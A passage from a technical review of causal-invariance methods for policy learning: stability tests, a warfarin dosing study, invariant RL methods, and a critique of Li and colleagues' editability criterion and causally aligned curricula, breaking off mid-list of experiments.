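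In the second experiment, the learner had to find the stable set. The old policy used both inputs, so the logs had the distortion described above. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested all four possible sets 500 times at each of five sample sizes, from 1,000 to 81,000 total observations. The stable set {X<sub>2</sub>} passed at a high rate at every sample size, while the pass rates for the other three fell gradually as the samples grew. For the same total number of observations, the test rejected unstable sets more often when the data came from more environments.

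A test at the 5% level should pass a stable set 95% of the time. In one setting, {X<sub>2</sub>} passed more often because the test had to estimate the expected reward. When the researchers supplied the true expected reward, the pass rate was close to 95%.

### The warfarin study

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose proper dose varies between patients. Saengkyongam and colleagues used data on 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents. The dataset gives each patient's optimal dose, so the researchers could compute the reward for any dose a policy might choose. They divided doses into low, medium and high, and based the reward on the distance between the patient's optimal dose and the middle of the chosen range. (The paper prints the distance itself as the reward, without the minus sign it needs.)

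The data don't record the continent, so the researchers sorted the groups into four clusters by the racial mix of their patients and treated each cluster as an environment. They kept the ten inputs that best predicted the optimal dose, two of them genetic, and simulated an old policy that chose doses using body mass index alone. They then trained each method on three clusters and tested it on the fourth.

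The invariant method took the 20 sets with the largest p-values and kept the three with the highest estimated reward. One comparison method chose sets by estimated reward alone, and another used all ten inputs. All three methods performed about equally well on every cluster. The paper's conclusion is that stability did not reduce performance, but the result also gives no evidence that stability improved it. The clusters may not have differed in ways that mattered.

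The researchers also used the test to look for causes of the reward. In large samples, with tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that the inputs common to all the passing sets are direct or indirect causes of the reward. Here the passing sets had no input in common. A weaker analysis found that at least one of two inputs, race and a gene called VKORC1, is a cause. Race may appear in this result partly because the researchers had used it to define the environments.

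The researchers hid the two genetic inputs and added an artificial one computed from them, with a different multiplier in each cluster, to create a case where invariance would matter. The old policy now used this input too. The invariant method did better than both rivals on most clusters and nearly matched a version set up in advance to ignore the artificial input. The exception was the third cluster, where the method failed to drop that input. The researchers suggest that the other three clusters may not have differed enough for the test to detect the instability.

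### Testing only the part that affects the choice

The residual test is stricter than a decision-maker needs, because it rejects every set if the environment changes all actions' rewards by the same amount. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) replaces it with a test for effect-invariance, which requires only that the differences between the actions' expected rewards stay the same.

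For two treatments, the linear version of this test models the reward as the sum of three parts:

- a main effect, which depends on the inputs and may differ between environments;
- a treatment effect, which depends only on the inputs in S;
- a correction to the treatment effect in each environment.

The set passes if the data are consistent with all the corrections being zero. The main effect can be complicated, and an error in modelling it could distort the other two parts. The method therefore reweights the data to match a test policy, as before, and subtracts that policy's probability of treatment from the treatment indicator. This keeps the estimates of the treatment effects accurate in large samples even if the model of the main effect is wrong.

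In the paper's opening example, the environment changes the reward directly but not the effect of treatment. The older kind of test gave a p-value of 0.01 for the observed input, which would mean discarding it even though it is useful. The new test gave 0.64, so the input is kept. In a partly simulated study of mobile health messages, a policy based on an effect-invariant set did better in new environments than one that used every input.

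### Sequences of actions: when each observation reveals the state

These tests apply to single decisions. In a Markov decision process, actions also change a state, which affects later rewards. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies families of such problems that share states, dynamics and rewards but differ in what the agent observes. One of its examples is a robot that washes dishes in kitchens with different wallpaper. The robot needs a summary of its observations that keeps the location and dirtiness of the dishes and ignores the wallpaper.

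They prove that the right summary consists of all the causes of the reward, including indirect ones. Direct causes aren't enough, because an agent also has to predict future rewards. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but the agent also needs both velocities to predict later ones.

Their first algorithm uses tests across environments to find the causes of the reward, then repeats the search on each cause it finds. It assumes linear relations, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. In a simulation with three variables and three training environments, it kept the two relevant variables. A predictor built on those two made no error when the researchers set the third to new values, while the error of a predictor built on all three could grow arbitrarily large.

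For images and other rich observations, the method uses neural networks to separate the shared state from everything specific to an environment. In one task, a simulated cart had to swing up a pole while an extra input showed a multiple of one of the true state variables. The multiple was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test. The method's performance fell much less from training to test than that of a standard algorithm trained on both training environments together.

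The theory rules out the kind of hidden variable that causes problems elsewhere by requiring that every observation identify the hidden state uniquely and that the same observation mean the same state in every environment. The noisy sensor from the first section breaks the first condition, since a reading of 1 can come from either state. A sensor that is always right in one environment and always wrong in another satisfies the first condition but breaks the second.

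The guarantee also holds only if no cause of the reward changes across environments, a condition given in the paper's appendix. It therefore does not apply if the distribution of a hidden cause shifts.

Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound on the error when observations are ambiguous. It is proportional to H − 1, where H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the state's value after the observation. A state with two possible values has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the bound is at most zero, and therefore uninformative, for a problem as simple as the sensor example. The researchers also show that a variable that stays constant in every training environment can end up in the summary and cause errors when it varies later.

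### Sequences of actions: looking for the same best action

In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) look for a summary of the observations such that a single policy based on it is optimal in every training environment. This condition is close to optimal-policy invariance, but it requires only that the environments share one optimal policy, not that their sets of optimal policies be identical.

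*Invariant Policy Optimization* treats training as a game to find an invariant policy. Each environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of them. Training updates each policy in turn to increase the average policy's reward in that environment. At an equilibrium, changing any one policy can't increase that reward further, and under some technical conditions the equilibria correspond to the invariant policies. The paper's algorithm, IPO, only approximates this process.

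One experiment was a control problem with a 20-dimensional state. The agent's observations contained full information about the state, plus 1,000 distracting measurements that were computed differently in each environment. The table gives the average cost in a new environment, where lower is better:

| Training environments | Ordinary training | Two-layer policy | IPO, fixed summary | Policy that sees only the true state |
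|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 32.1 |

The two-layer policy, a larger model that tends to settle on simpler solutions, did better than IPO when there were only 100 distracting measurements and five training environments. Its cost was 36.3, compared with 42.5 for IPO with a fixed summary and 38.5 for IPO with a learned one.

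In a second task, a robot had to use a key to open a door and reach a goal. Training used red and green keys, and the test used grey ones. Both IPO and ordinary training scored 0.94 on the training colours. On grey keys, IPO scored 0.85 and ordinary training 0.80, and IPO's results varied much less between runs.

The third task is the closest to a shift in a hidden variable, because the robot couldn't observe the friction in a door's hinge. It trained at friction levels of 0 and 0.1. At a level of 1.5, it opened 81.0% of doors after IPO training and 78.2% after ordinary training, a small difference given that the standard deviations across five runs were about 13 points. The robot's technique differed more clearly. It learned to hook the handle in all five IPO runs, but in three of the five ordinary runs it learned to push with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors.

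Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new environments to future work. In the sensor example, if the training environments have p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 and a sensor that is 90% accurate, IPO's principle correctly accepts following the sensor, although the graph test finds no stable set of inputs. If p is instead 0.5 and the training environments have sensors that are 80% and 90% accurate, following the sensor is optimal in both, so IPO's principle accepts it again. But that policy earns 0.1 in a target environment where the sensor is right only 10% of the time.

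### When the old policy knew something the log doesn't show

The resampling test assumes that the old policy used only recorded inputs. That assumption is false in the first section's example, where doctors chose treatments by patients' unrecorded age at the first clinic and by coin toss at the second. Resampling balances the number of patients on each treatment but not their ages, so the treatments still rank in the wrong order in the first clinic's log. With enough data, the test would report a difference between the clinics, although treatment 0 is best at both.

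*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) approaches this problem through sensitivity analysis. The analyst assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced past treatment, then works out the range of values a policy could have. The method estimates the tightest possible bound and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed value. It can also look for improvements on an existing standard of care. It shows how much a conclusion from one log depends on the assumption underlying the test, but it doesn't check whether a policy will remain best elsewhere.

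Most research on reinforcement learning still leaves out hidden confounders, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eleven test environments for problems such as confounding and misleading inputs. One of their algorithms eliminated at least 99.8% of the performance gap that misleading inputs caused in versions of CartPole. But the algorithm is designed to ignore those inputs, so the result probably provides little evidence about whether an agent could identify them from data. Another algorithm, which learns from confounded logs using proxies for the hidden variable, earned 65% more reward under confounding.

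*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) creates confounding by hiding parts of the state in simulated robot tasks. In statistical tests on a hopping robot, every hidden part was related to both the logged action and the next state after accounting for the visible parts. These tests need the hidden values, so a benchmark's designer can run them but an agent with only the log can't.

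## A criterion for sequences of decisions, 2024

The methods for sequences of actions in the previous section offer no guarantee when a hidden variable affects both what the agent sees and its reward. Li and colleagues (ICLR 2024) prove a guarantee that allows such confounders but requires a causal diagram. Their test identifies which parts of an environment a designer can alter without changing the best decision rules for chosen actions.

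The 2024 criterion was developed for curriculum learning, in which an agent practises on easier versions of a task before facing the real one. This setting suits a graph test because the designer builds the easier versions and so knows exactly which mechanisms differ, which an analyst comparing two hospitals rarely knows.

### Target tasks, source tasks and the test

A target task consists of a structural causal model, a list of actions X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and so on, the inputs S<sub>i</sub> that the decision rule for each action X<sub>i</sub> may use, and a function that turns the reward variables Y into a single number. An action can't be an effect of later actions, and its inputs can't be effects of that action or of later ones.

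A source task has the same diagram, actions, inputs, and reward function as the target. It differs only in the mechanisms or hidden inputs of certain variables, and Li and colleagues call these differences edits. Keeping the same diagram still leaves the designer a lot of freedom. For example, a mechanism may ignore its inputs, so the designer can fix a variable at one value.

To check whether a set of edits is safe for an action X<sub>i</sub>:

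1. Draw the diagram with the policy in place, so that the only arrows into each action come from its inputs.
2. Add a selection node τ that points at every edited variable.
3. Find the reward variables downstream of X<sub>i</sub>.
4. Check whether X<sub>i</sub> and S<sub>i</sub> together d-separate τ from those rewards.

In symbols, the last step requires

τ ⊥ Y ∩ De(X<sub>i</sub>) | X<sub>i</sub>, S<sub>i</sub>,

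where De(X<sub>i</sub>) contains X<sub>i</sub> and everything it influences. A set of variables is editable for a group of actions if it passes for every action in the group. With a single action, this is the graph test from the sensor example. It is also the relevance test of Koller and Milch, applied to an edited mechanism instead of another decision's rule.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that if a set is editable for X<sub>i</sub>, the source and target have the same optimal decision rule for X<sub>i</sub> at every input that can occur in both when the agent acts optimally in each. The theorem also requires that the rewards be additive and that the problem be soluble, meaning that no two decision rules depend on each other, but its wording omits both conditions.

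### The coloured boxes

The paper's main example is a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a goal. At each step a hidden variable U<sub>i</sub> is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The box looks blue when U<sub>i</sub> = 1 and yellow when U<sub>i</sub> = 0. Pushing it into the goal gives a reward of 10 if U<sub>i</sub> = 0 and −10 if U<sub>i</sub> = 1, and any other move gives −0.1. The agent sees its own location L<sub>i</sub>, the box's location B<sub>i</sub> and the colour C<sub>i</sub>.

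In the target task the colour reveals U<sub>i</sub>, so an agent with the box beside the goal should push if the box is yellow and wait if it is blue. Suppose a designer paints the box yellow at every step to give the agent more practice with yellow boxes. The paint has no effect on U<sub>i</sub>, so the expected reward for pushing becomes

1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−10) = −5.

The penalty for waiting is only 0.1. When the agent sees a yellow box beside the goal, the best action is therefore to push in the target but to wait in the source. In a demonstration by Li and colleagues, an agent whose training tasks included repainted boxes learned to avoid pushing the box.

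How much harm the paint does depends on u, the probability that U<sub>i</sub> is 1. Pushing a painted box earns 10 − 20u on average, which is better than −0.1 whenever u is below 0.505, so with u = 1/2 the agent should push a yellow box in both tasks.

If the box is painted blue instead, the best action beside the goal stays the same, because waiting is better than pushing a blue box in both tasks. But the rest of the policy changes. In the target, the agent should bring the box to the goal and wait there until it turns yellow. When the box is always blue, pushing it in is never worthwhile, so it doesn't matter where the agent takes it.

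### Which edits pass

In the game's diagram, the locations and the action at one step influence the locations at the next. The box's location and the action influence that step's reward, and a two-headed arrow joins the colour to the reward.

An edit to the colour fails the test for the action at that step because the agent looks at the colour, which opens the path τ → C<sub>i</sub> ↔ Y<sub>i</sub> at the collider C<sub>i</sub>.

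An edit to the starting locations passes the criterion for every action. At the first step, the agent sees the locations L<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>1</sub>, and conditioning on them blocks the paths from the edit to all the rewards. At the second step, the agent sees only L<sub>2</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>, but this is enough because the starting locations can affect later rewards only through them.

The second step also shows why the test covers only downstream rewards. The box's starting location affects the first reward directly, and nothing the agent sees at step 2 blocks the path τ → B<sub>1</sub> → Y<sub>1</sub>. If the test included Y<sub>1</sub>, it would fail. But Y<sub>1</sub> is already fixed when the agent chooses X<sub>2</sub>, so this reward adds the same amount to the total whatever the agent does next.

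With three steps, the largest editable sets are:

| Actions whose rules should stay the same | Largest editable set |
|---|---|
| X<sub>3</sub> | all locations; the colours at steps 1 and 2 |
| X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> | the locations at steps 1 and 2; the colour at step 1 |
| X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> | the locations at step 1 |

Editing the colour at step 1 is safe for the later actions because the box gets a new colour at each step. Editing the locations at step 3 is safe for X<sub>3</sub> but not for X<sub>2</sub>, because it changes where the agent and the box end up after a move, which can change the best move at step 2.

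The same distinction limits a remark by Li and colleagues in the paper's appendix that all state variables are editable if the agent observes every direct cause of its rewards. This is true of a state variable for actions taken at that step or later, but not for earlier actions. For example, suppose an agent chooses the left or right door, sees which room it has entered, and earns 10 in the red room. If the right door leads to the red room in the target and the left door does in the source, the best first action differs between the two, although nothing is hidden. The test detects this because the path from τ through the second state to its reward is open at the first action.

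### Finding the largest editable set

The FindMaxEdit algorithm goes through the variables that are neither actions nor rewards one at a time. It adds each variable to the set, runs the separation test for each chosen action, and removes the variable if any test fails.

The order in which it considers the variables doesn't affect the result. Every path from τ begins with an arrow into one edited variable, so a set fails only if at least one of its members would fail alone. The variables that pass individually therefore form the largest editable set, and every subset of it is editable too. (Sets of inputs for a policy don't have this property, because observing one more variable can open a path.) In the table's first row, the largest set has eight members, so there are 256 editable sets, including the empty one.

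FindMaxEdit never checks reward variables, although the definition allows some edits to them. A designer who cares only about X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> could also change how the game computes the first reward.

For n variables, m arrows and d actions, the paper gives two different bounds on the algorithm's running time, d(n + m) in the text and dn<sup>2</sup> in the appendix. The algorithm runs at most n × d separation tests, each taking time proportional to n + m, so the total is of order dn(n + m). The bound in the text leaves out the loop over variables. The bound in the appendix is right if the number of arrows grows no faster than the number of variables.

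A different implementation could reach the lower bound. Koller and Milch point out that one run of the Bayes-Ball search algorithm finds every decision relevant to a given decision. The same search finds every variable whose mechanism is relevant, so one search per action is enough. A 100-step game has 300 location and colour variables, so FindMaxEdit could need up to 30,000 separation tests, while the alternative needs 100 searches.

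### Why the theorem holds in soluble problems

The proof takes the actions in the order an analyst could optimise them. Li and colleagues get this order from a relevance graph, which has an arrow from one action to another when the second depends on the first's rule. In the box game, the order starts with the last action.

For an action X<sub>i</sub> with input s, the best choice x maximises the expected sum of the downstream rewards, given s, x and the rules of the actions that X<sub>i</sub> relies on. If this expected sum is the same in the source and target for every x, the best choices are the same.

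Suppose X<sub>i</sub> relies on no other action. By the separation test, the downstream rewards have the same distribution in both tasks once s and x are known, so the best rule for X<sub>i</sub> is the same.

If X<sub>i</sub> relies on other actions, the argument also requires their best rules to be the same in both tasks. By the paper's Lemma 1, in a soluble problem, an edit that passes for X<sub>i</sub> also passes for every action that X<sub>i</sub> relies on, directly or through a chain. By induction, those actions have the same best rules in both tasks. Under those rules, the separation test for X<sub>i</sub> again implies that the expected rewards are equal.

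To see why the lemma is true, suppose that X<sub>1</sub> relies on a later action X<sub>2</sub>, and that an edit passes for X<sub>1</sub> but fails for X<sub>2</sub>. This could happen in two ways:

- At X<sub>1</sub> the agent knew something that blocked the path, and by X<sub>2</sub> it has forgotten it. The first choice may have depended on the forgotten fact, so what the agent can infer about that fact at X<sub>2</sub> depends on the rule it used at X<sub>1</sub>. Each action then relies on the other, and the problem isn't soluble.
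- At X<sub>2</sub> the agent has learned something new that opened the path at a collider. The edit then affects what the agent learns, which affects its choice at X<sub>2</sub> and the rewards that follow. Those rewards are downstream of X<sub>1</sub> too, so the edit would already have failed for X<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose the designer has edited the starting locations in the three-step game. At X<sub>3</sub>, the agent knows everything relevant to Y<sub>3</sub> from the current locations and colour, so the best rule is the same in both tasks. The value of each choice at X<sub>2</sub> depends on Y<sub>2</sub>, Y<sub>3</sub> and the rule for X<sub>3</sub>. None of these has changed, so the best rule for X<sub>2</sub> is also the same. The same reasoning applies to X<sub>1</sub>.

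In a soluble problem, how the agent breaks ties between later actions doesn't affect which first action is best. Once the agent has its inputs at X<sub>2</sub>, anything else it knew at X<sub>1</sub> doesn't help it predict the rewards downstream of X<sub>2</sub>, so two choices that are equally good at X<sub>2</sub> are equally good whatever happened at X<sub>1</sub>.

The lemma also reduces the number of tests. In the box game the first action relies on all the others, directly or through a chain, so an edit that passes for X<sub>1</sub> passes for every action, as the nested sets in the table show. The paper applies this shortcut to every action earlier in the solving order, which is too broad if the order includes unrelated actions. For example, an agent might set a thermostat and separately switch a lamp, with a separate reward for each. Either decision can come first in the solving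 order, and a change that affects only the lamp's reward passes for the thermostat but not for the lamp.

### Rewards have to add up

The paper's definition of a task allows any function of the reward variables. The proof, however, discards the rewards that aren't downstream of the action, which is valid only if that function is a sum. Li and colleagues introduce this assumption midway through the proof.

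The theorem can fail even for a single action if the objective isn't the expected sum of rewards. Suppose a contestant wins a prize by scoring at least 3 points over two rounds. The first-round score depends only on luck, and the contestant doesn't learn it. In the second round, the contestant can take 1 point for certain or gamble on a 40% chance of 3 points and a 60% chance of 0. In the source, the first round always gives 2 points, so the certain point always wins the prize and the gamble wins it only 40% of the time. In the target, the first round always gives 0 points, so only the gamble can win. This edit to the first round passes the criterion because it has no connection to the second-round score, which is the only reward downstream of the choice, but it changes the best action.

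Even when the total is a sum, whether a harmless edit passes the criterion can depend on how an analyst draws that sum in the diagram. Editing a charge that the agent's moves don't affect is harmless, but the edit passes only if the charge has its own reward node, as with the added bonus in the section on influence diagrams.

Combining rewards can also make a soluble problem look insoluble. Suppose the designer of the box game draws only the final score, as one node with arrows from the variables of every step. At X<sub>2</sub> the agent doesn't see what it did at X<sub>1</sub>, and the path from X<sub>1</sub> to the score is open. The game hasn't changed, but in this graph X<sub>2</sub> relies on X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>1</sub> relies on X<sub>2</sub>, so the theorem no longer applies. An edit to the starting locations, which passed for every action when each step had its own reward, now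 fails for X<sub>2</sub>.

### Harmless changes that fail

Passing the test is sufficient for the best rule to stay the same, but it isn't necessary. Suppose the designer of the box game leaves the colours alone and lowers the probability that U<sub>i</sub> = 1 from 3/4 to 1/4. The agent should still push a yellow box and wait when the box is blue, because the colour still shows exactly what U<sub>i</sub> is. But the test fails, because the path τ → U<sub>i</sub> → Y<sub>i</sub> is open in a diagram that shows U<sub>i</sub> as a node. In the paper's own diagram, which uses a two-headed arrow, τ has to point at both the colour and the reward.

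The diagram doesn't show that the colour is a perfect signal. If the signal were noisy, a change in the hidden variable's distribution could reverse the best action, as it did in the sensor example, so the test has to reject both the perfect and the noisy case.

An analyst who knows that the colour determines U<sub>i</sub> can draw U<sub>i</sub> as one of the agent's inputs. Knowing U<sub>i</sub> blocks the path from τ, so the edit passes the criterion. This redrawing is valid only if every environment leaves the colour's mechanism unchanged, because an agent can't infer U<sub>i</sub> from the colour of a painted box.

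*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a similar gain from knowing that one variable determines another. If an agent follows a deterministic rule, anyone who knows all the inputs to a decision also knows the decision. This can make variables independent even when ordinary d-separation finds an open path between them.

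### When actions rely on each other in a circle

Li and colleagues state Theorem 1 for all target tasks and require solubility only for a later theorem about whole curricula. The following counterexample is easy to check by hand, though it doesn't come from the literature.

A hidden coin H is 1 with probability p. The agent sees H when it chooses X<sub>1</sub>, which is 0 or 1. A variable Z then copies X<sub>1</sub>. When the agent chooses X<sub>2</sub>, it sees only Z and has forgotten H. It earns 1 if X<sub>2</sub> = H and loses 0.01 if X<sub>1</sub> = 1.

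The agent can use its first action to record the coin's value for later. Setting X<sub>1</sub> = H incurs a penalty of 0.01 whenever the coin is 1. Setting X<sub>1</sub> to the opposite of H conveys the same information but incurs the penalty whenever the coin is 0. The code with the lower expected penalty uses the penalized action for the rarer side of the coin.

| Rule for X<sub>1</sub> | Rule for X<sub>2</sub> | Expected reward at p = 0.4 | Expected reward at p = 0.6 |
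|---|---|---|---|
| same as H | same as Z | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| opposite of H | opposite of Z | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| always 0 | the more common side | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The best rule for X<sub>1</sub> is therefore to match H at p = 0.4 and to take the opposite value at p = 0.6. Both values of H can occur in both environments, and for each value the best action differs between the environments.

The edit to p nevertheless passes the test for X<sub>1</sub>. The selection node points at H, which the agent sees at that step, and knowing H blocks every path from τ to the reward. The test's result is correct if the rule for X<sub>2</sub> stays fixed. If X<sub>2</sub> copies Z, for example, the best X<sub>1</sub> is H whatever p is. But the best rules for X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> depend on each other, so when p changes, the agent does best by changing both.

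Carey and colleagues use the same mechanism to study when an agent benefits from observing its own earlier action. In their example, the agent observes a fair coin before its first decision, observes only that decision before its second, and receives a reward of 1 if the second decision matches the coin. Using the first decision as a message about the coin raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. Their example has no penalty for sending messages, so the two codes would tie even with a biased coin, whereas the penalty of 0.01 breaks the tie.

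The loss can be much larger than this. Suppose an agent takes its rule for X<sub>1</sub> from the source, where p = 0.4, and its rule for X<sub>2</sub> from an optimal policy for the target, where p = 0.6. It then sends its message in one code and reads it in the other, so X<sub>2</sub> never matches the coin and the expected reward is −0.006.

Adjusting X<sub>2</sub> to the transferred rule prevents that mismatch but not every loss. If the message reduces the reward by 0.5 and p changes from 0.2 to 0.8, an agent that keeps the source's rule for X<sub>1</sub> can earn at most 0.6 in the target, where the best policy earns 0.9.

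The error is in how the proof handles actions that depend on each other in a circle. Li and colleagues merge these actions into one, which takes all their inputs, and then optimise it separately for each combination of inputs. In the example, this means choosing X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> with both H and Z known. An agent that knew H when choosing X<sub>2</sub> would have no use for a message, so it would set X<sub>1</sub> = 0 and X<sub>2</sub> = H whatever p is. The best policy for the merged problem therefore does stay the same, but the real agent can't follow it because it doesn't know H when choosing X<sub>2</sub>.

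The merging step also assumes that the rules being optimised do not affect how often each combination of inputs occurs. This assumption fails here because Z is a copy of X<sub>1</sub>.

Theorem 1 also fails for the dispatcher and driver in the section on influence diagrams, where a change in the ice passes the test for the dispatcher's decision although the battery should move. A partial remedy in the proof is to draw an arrow from each action in a circle to every reward that any action in that circle affects. The reward for avoiding ice is then downstream of the dispatcher's decision, so the change fails the test, as it should. The remedy doesn't help in the coin example, where the reward is already downstream of both actions.

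The proof by induction does work for soluble problems. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define solubility by a d-separation test much like the one Lauritzen and Nilsson use, and they define the total utility as a sum. With both conditions added, the theorem reads:

*In a soluble problem whose total reward is the sum of its reward variables, if a set of edits passes the separation test for an action, the source and target have the same best choices for that action at every input that can occur in both under optimal policies.*

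Perfect memory guarantees solubility, but the box game is soluble without memory, because the current locations and colour contain everything relevant to later rewards. If the agent sees only the current screen and earlier screens contained useful clues, a problem may not be soluble, because the agent could use its moves to record those clues for later.

For such problems, it is still sensible to follow the precaution from the section on influence diagrams and also test every action that the chosen one relies on. In the coin example, the edit to p fails the test for X<sub>2</sub>, because the agent doesn't see H at that step and the path from H to the reward is open. This example doesn't prove that the precaution always works. Giving the agent more memory is more reliable, when the designer can do so. If the agent still knows H at the second step, the problem becomes soluble, and the best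 first action is 0 at every p.

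## Training across a series of altered environments, 2024 to 2026

A designer can use the editability test to identify which decision rules an agent can safely learn in one altered environment. Curriculum learning trains the agent in many such environments in turn, and a single policy has to work across all of them. Training in one environment may undo what the agent learned in the previous one.

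Li and colleagues trace the idea of training on a planned sequence of tasks to 1985, when researchers used one to train a system to balance a pole on a cart. Today a program called a curriculum generator often picks the tasks. It changes parameters such as the starting position and judges each candidate task by a measure such as its difficulty or its similarity to the target task. Neither measure shows whether the best policy in the candidate task is also best in the target task.

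### How one task can overwrite another

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that acts twice. Before its first action X<sub>1</sub>, it sees H, which is 1 with probability 0.1, and it earns 0.5 if X<sub>1</sub> differs from H. A gate Z is then either open (1) or shut (0). Before its second action X<sub>2</sub>, the agent sees only the gate. It earns 1 if the gate is open and X<sub>2</sub> equals H. (The paper's formula for this reward lacks brackets, but only this reading gives the paper's totals.)

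In the target, the gate is open half the time whatever the agent does. The best policy sets X<sub>1</sub> to the opposite of H, which always earns 0.5, and sets X<sub>2</sub> to 0, which earns another 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The first source task raises the probability that H = 1 to 0.9, so the best second action becomes 1. In the second source task, H is as rare as in the target, but the gate opens exactly when X<sub>1</sub> = 0. The agent then does best to choose X<sub>1</sub> = 0 every time, because an open gate is worth more than the first reward. Each policy earns the following in the target:

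| Policy learned in | Rule for X<sub>1</sub> | Rule for X<sub>2</sub> | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | opposite of H | always 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| First source task | opposite of H | always 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Second source task | always 0 | always 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training on each source task teaches the agent one of the two target rules but spoils the other, which Li and colleagues call policy overwriting. Repeating the tasks doesn't help, because the total alternates between 0.55 and 0.50.

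### Checking the example against the theory

The paper presents both source tasks as aligned with the target for one action each, but the example doesn't meet the theory's own conditions.

The problem isn't soluble, because the rules for X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> rely on each other. When the agent chooses X<sub>2</sub>, it knows Z but has forgotten H and X<sub>1</sub>. A dummy parent added to X<sub>1</sub> represents the rule for that action. The path dummy → X<sub>1</sub> ← H → Y<sub>2</sub>, where Y<sub>2</sub> is the second reward, has a collider at X<sub>1</sub>. Z is an effect of X<sub>1</sub>, so observing Z opens the path, and X<sub>2</sub> therefore relies on X<sub>1</sub>. X<sub>1</sub> also relies on X<sub>2</sub>, because both actions can influence Y<sub>2</sub>.

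This dependence does not appear in the target's numbers, because the gate's randomness there hides any effect of X<sub>1</sub>. It does matter in the second source task. If the agent sets X<sub>1</sub> to the opposite of H in that task, an open gate means that H = 1, and the best second action is 1. If the agent always sets X<sub>1</sub> to 0, it learns nothing about H from an open gate, and the best second action is 0.

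Second, the edit to the gate fails the test for X<sub>2</sub> because the selection node τ points at Z, and observing Z opens the path τ → Z ← X<sub>1</sub> ← H → Y<sub>2</sub>. The best second action happens to be the same in this source task as in the target, but the test can't guarantee it.

Overwriting can happen even when the problem is soluble and every task passes the test, a case the example above leaves open. The agent from the previous section, which sets a thermostat and separately switches a lamp, provides an example. It is cold with probability 0.9 and dark with probability 0.9, and the agent observes neither. Matching the heating to the weather earns 2, and matching the lamp to the darkness earns 1. The best policy is to turn both on, which earns 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7 on average.

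One source task lowers the probability of darkness to 0.1. This edit meets the criterion for the thermostat, but the agent learns to leave the lamp off, and its policy earns 1.9 in the target. Another makes cold weather rare. That edit meets the criterion for the lamp, but the agent learns to leave the heating off and earns 1.1. Training on these two tasks doesn't produce the best policy in either order.

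The box game is an easier case, because an edit that passes for one action also passes for every later one. A designer can therefore always sort the game's tasks so that nothing approved is lost. The order still matters, because an agent that masters the whole game and then practises with the first box painted may unlearn its first move.

### Nested sets of actions

Li and colleagues define a causally aligned curriculum as one in which the set of decision rules that are optimal in both the current source task and the target never loses a member. Their Theorem 3 gives two sufficient conditions for this in a soluble target task:

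1. The edits in each source task pass the test for some group of actions.
2. Each task's group contains the whole group from the task before.

The theorem's wording slightly overstates what these conditions guarantee. They protect the approved rules but don't ensure that reward in the target rises from one task to the next. Suppose one task lowers the probability of darkness from 0.9 to 0.8 and the next lowers it to 0.1. Both edits pass the test only for the thermostat, so the groups are nested. After the first task the agent still turns on the lamp and earns 2.7 in the target, but after the second it leaves the lamp off and earns 1.9. The second task removes the lamp's rule from the shared set. That rule was correct by luck, and the test never approved it.

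The algorithm FindCausalCurriculum meets both conditions by working backwards. It starts with the last action, uses FindMaxEdit to find that action's largest editable set, and has a generator produce a task that alters only variables in that set. It then does the same for the last two actions together, the last three, and so on. The tasks teach only the end of the game at first and allow many changes, but fewer changes are possible by the final task, which teaches every move. In the box game, this is like placing the player and the box next to the goal and then moving them further away.

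An appendix describes a version that builds the curriculum during training. To save time, it tests each new group of edits only against the action it has just added. This shortcut fails for unrelated actions, as the previous section explained. After teaching the thermostat action, the algorithm would test the next edits only against the lamp action, so it could choose edits that make cold weather rare. The first version prevents this by testing edits against every action taught so far.

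### Covering the situations the target contains

The invariance guarantee covers only inputs that occur in both the training and target environments, so a causally aligned curriculum can still leave an agent unprepared for situations that never arise in training.

Theorem 5 adds the missing condition that, for each action, every input that can occur under the target's optimal policy must also occur in at least one source task approved for that action. If this holds and the last source task is approved for all the actions, then by the theorem the policy at the end of the curriculum is optimal in the target.

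The agent also has to remember what it learned. The theorem describes the final policy only as optimal in the last source task, which doesn't constrain how it acts on inputs missing from that task. Suppose the target starts the box on either side of the goal, the first task always starts it on the left, and the last always on the right. Together the tasks cover both starting positions, and changing the position is safe for every action, but a policy can be optimal in the last task and useless with the box on the left. The proof assumes that the agent keeps its earlier rules, which a neural network may not do after long training on later tasks. Ending with the target itself, or continuing to mix in earlier tasks, would reduce this risk.

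Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure whether a curriculum has covered all the necessary inputs, and that the agent may move on from a source task before reaching the optimum.

### Experiments in three games

The researchers tested four existing generators with and without a causal filter, which removes any edit that fails the test:

- ALP-GMM favours tasks on which the agent's performance is changing quickly.
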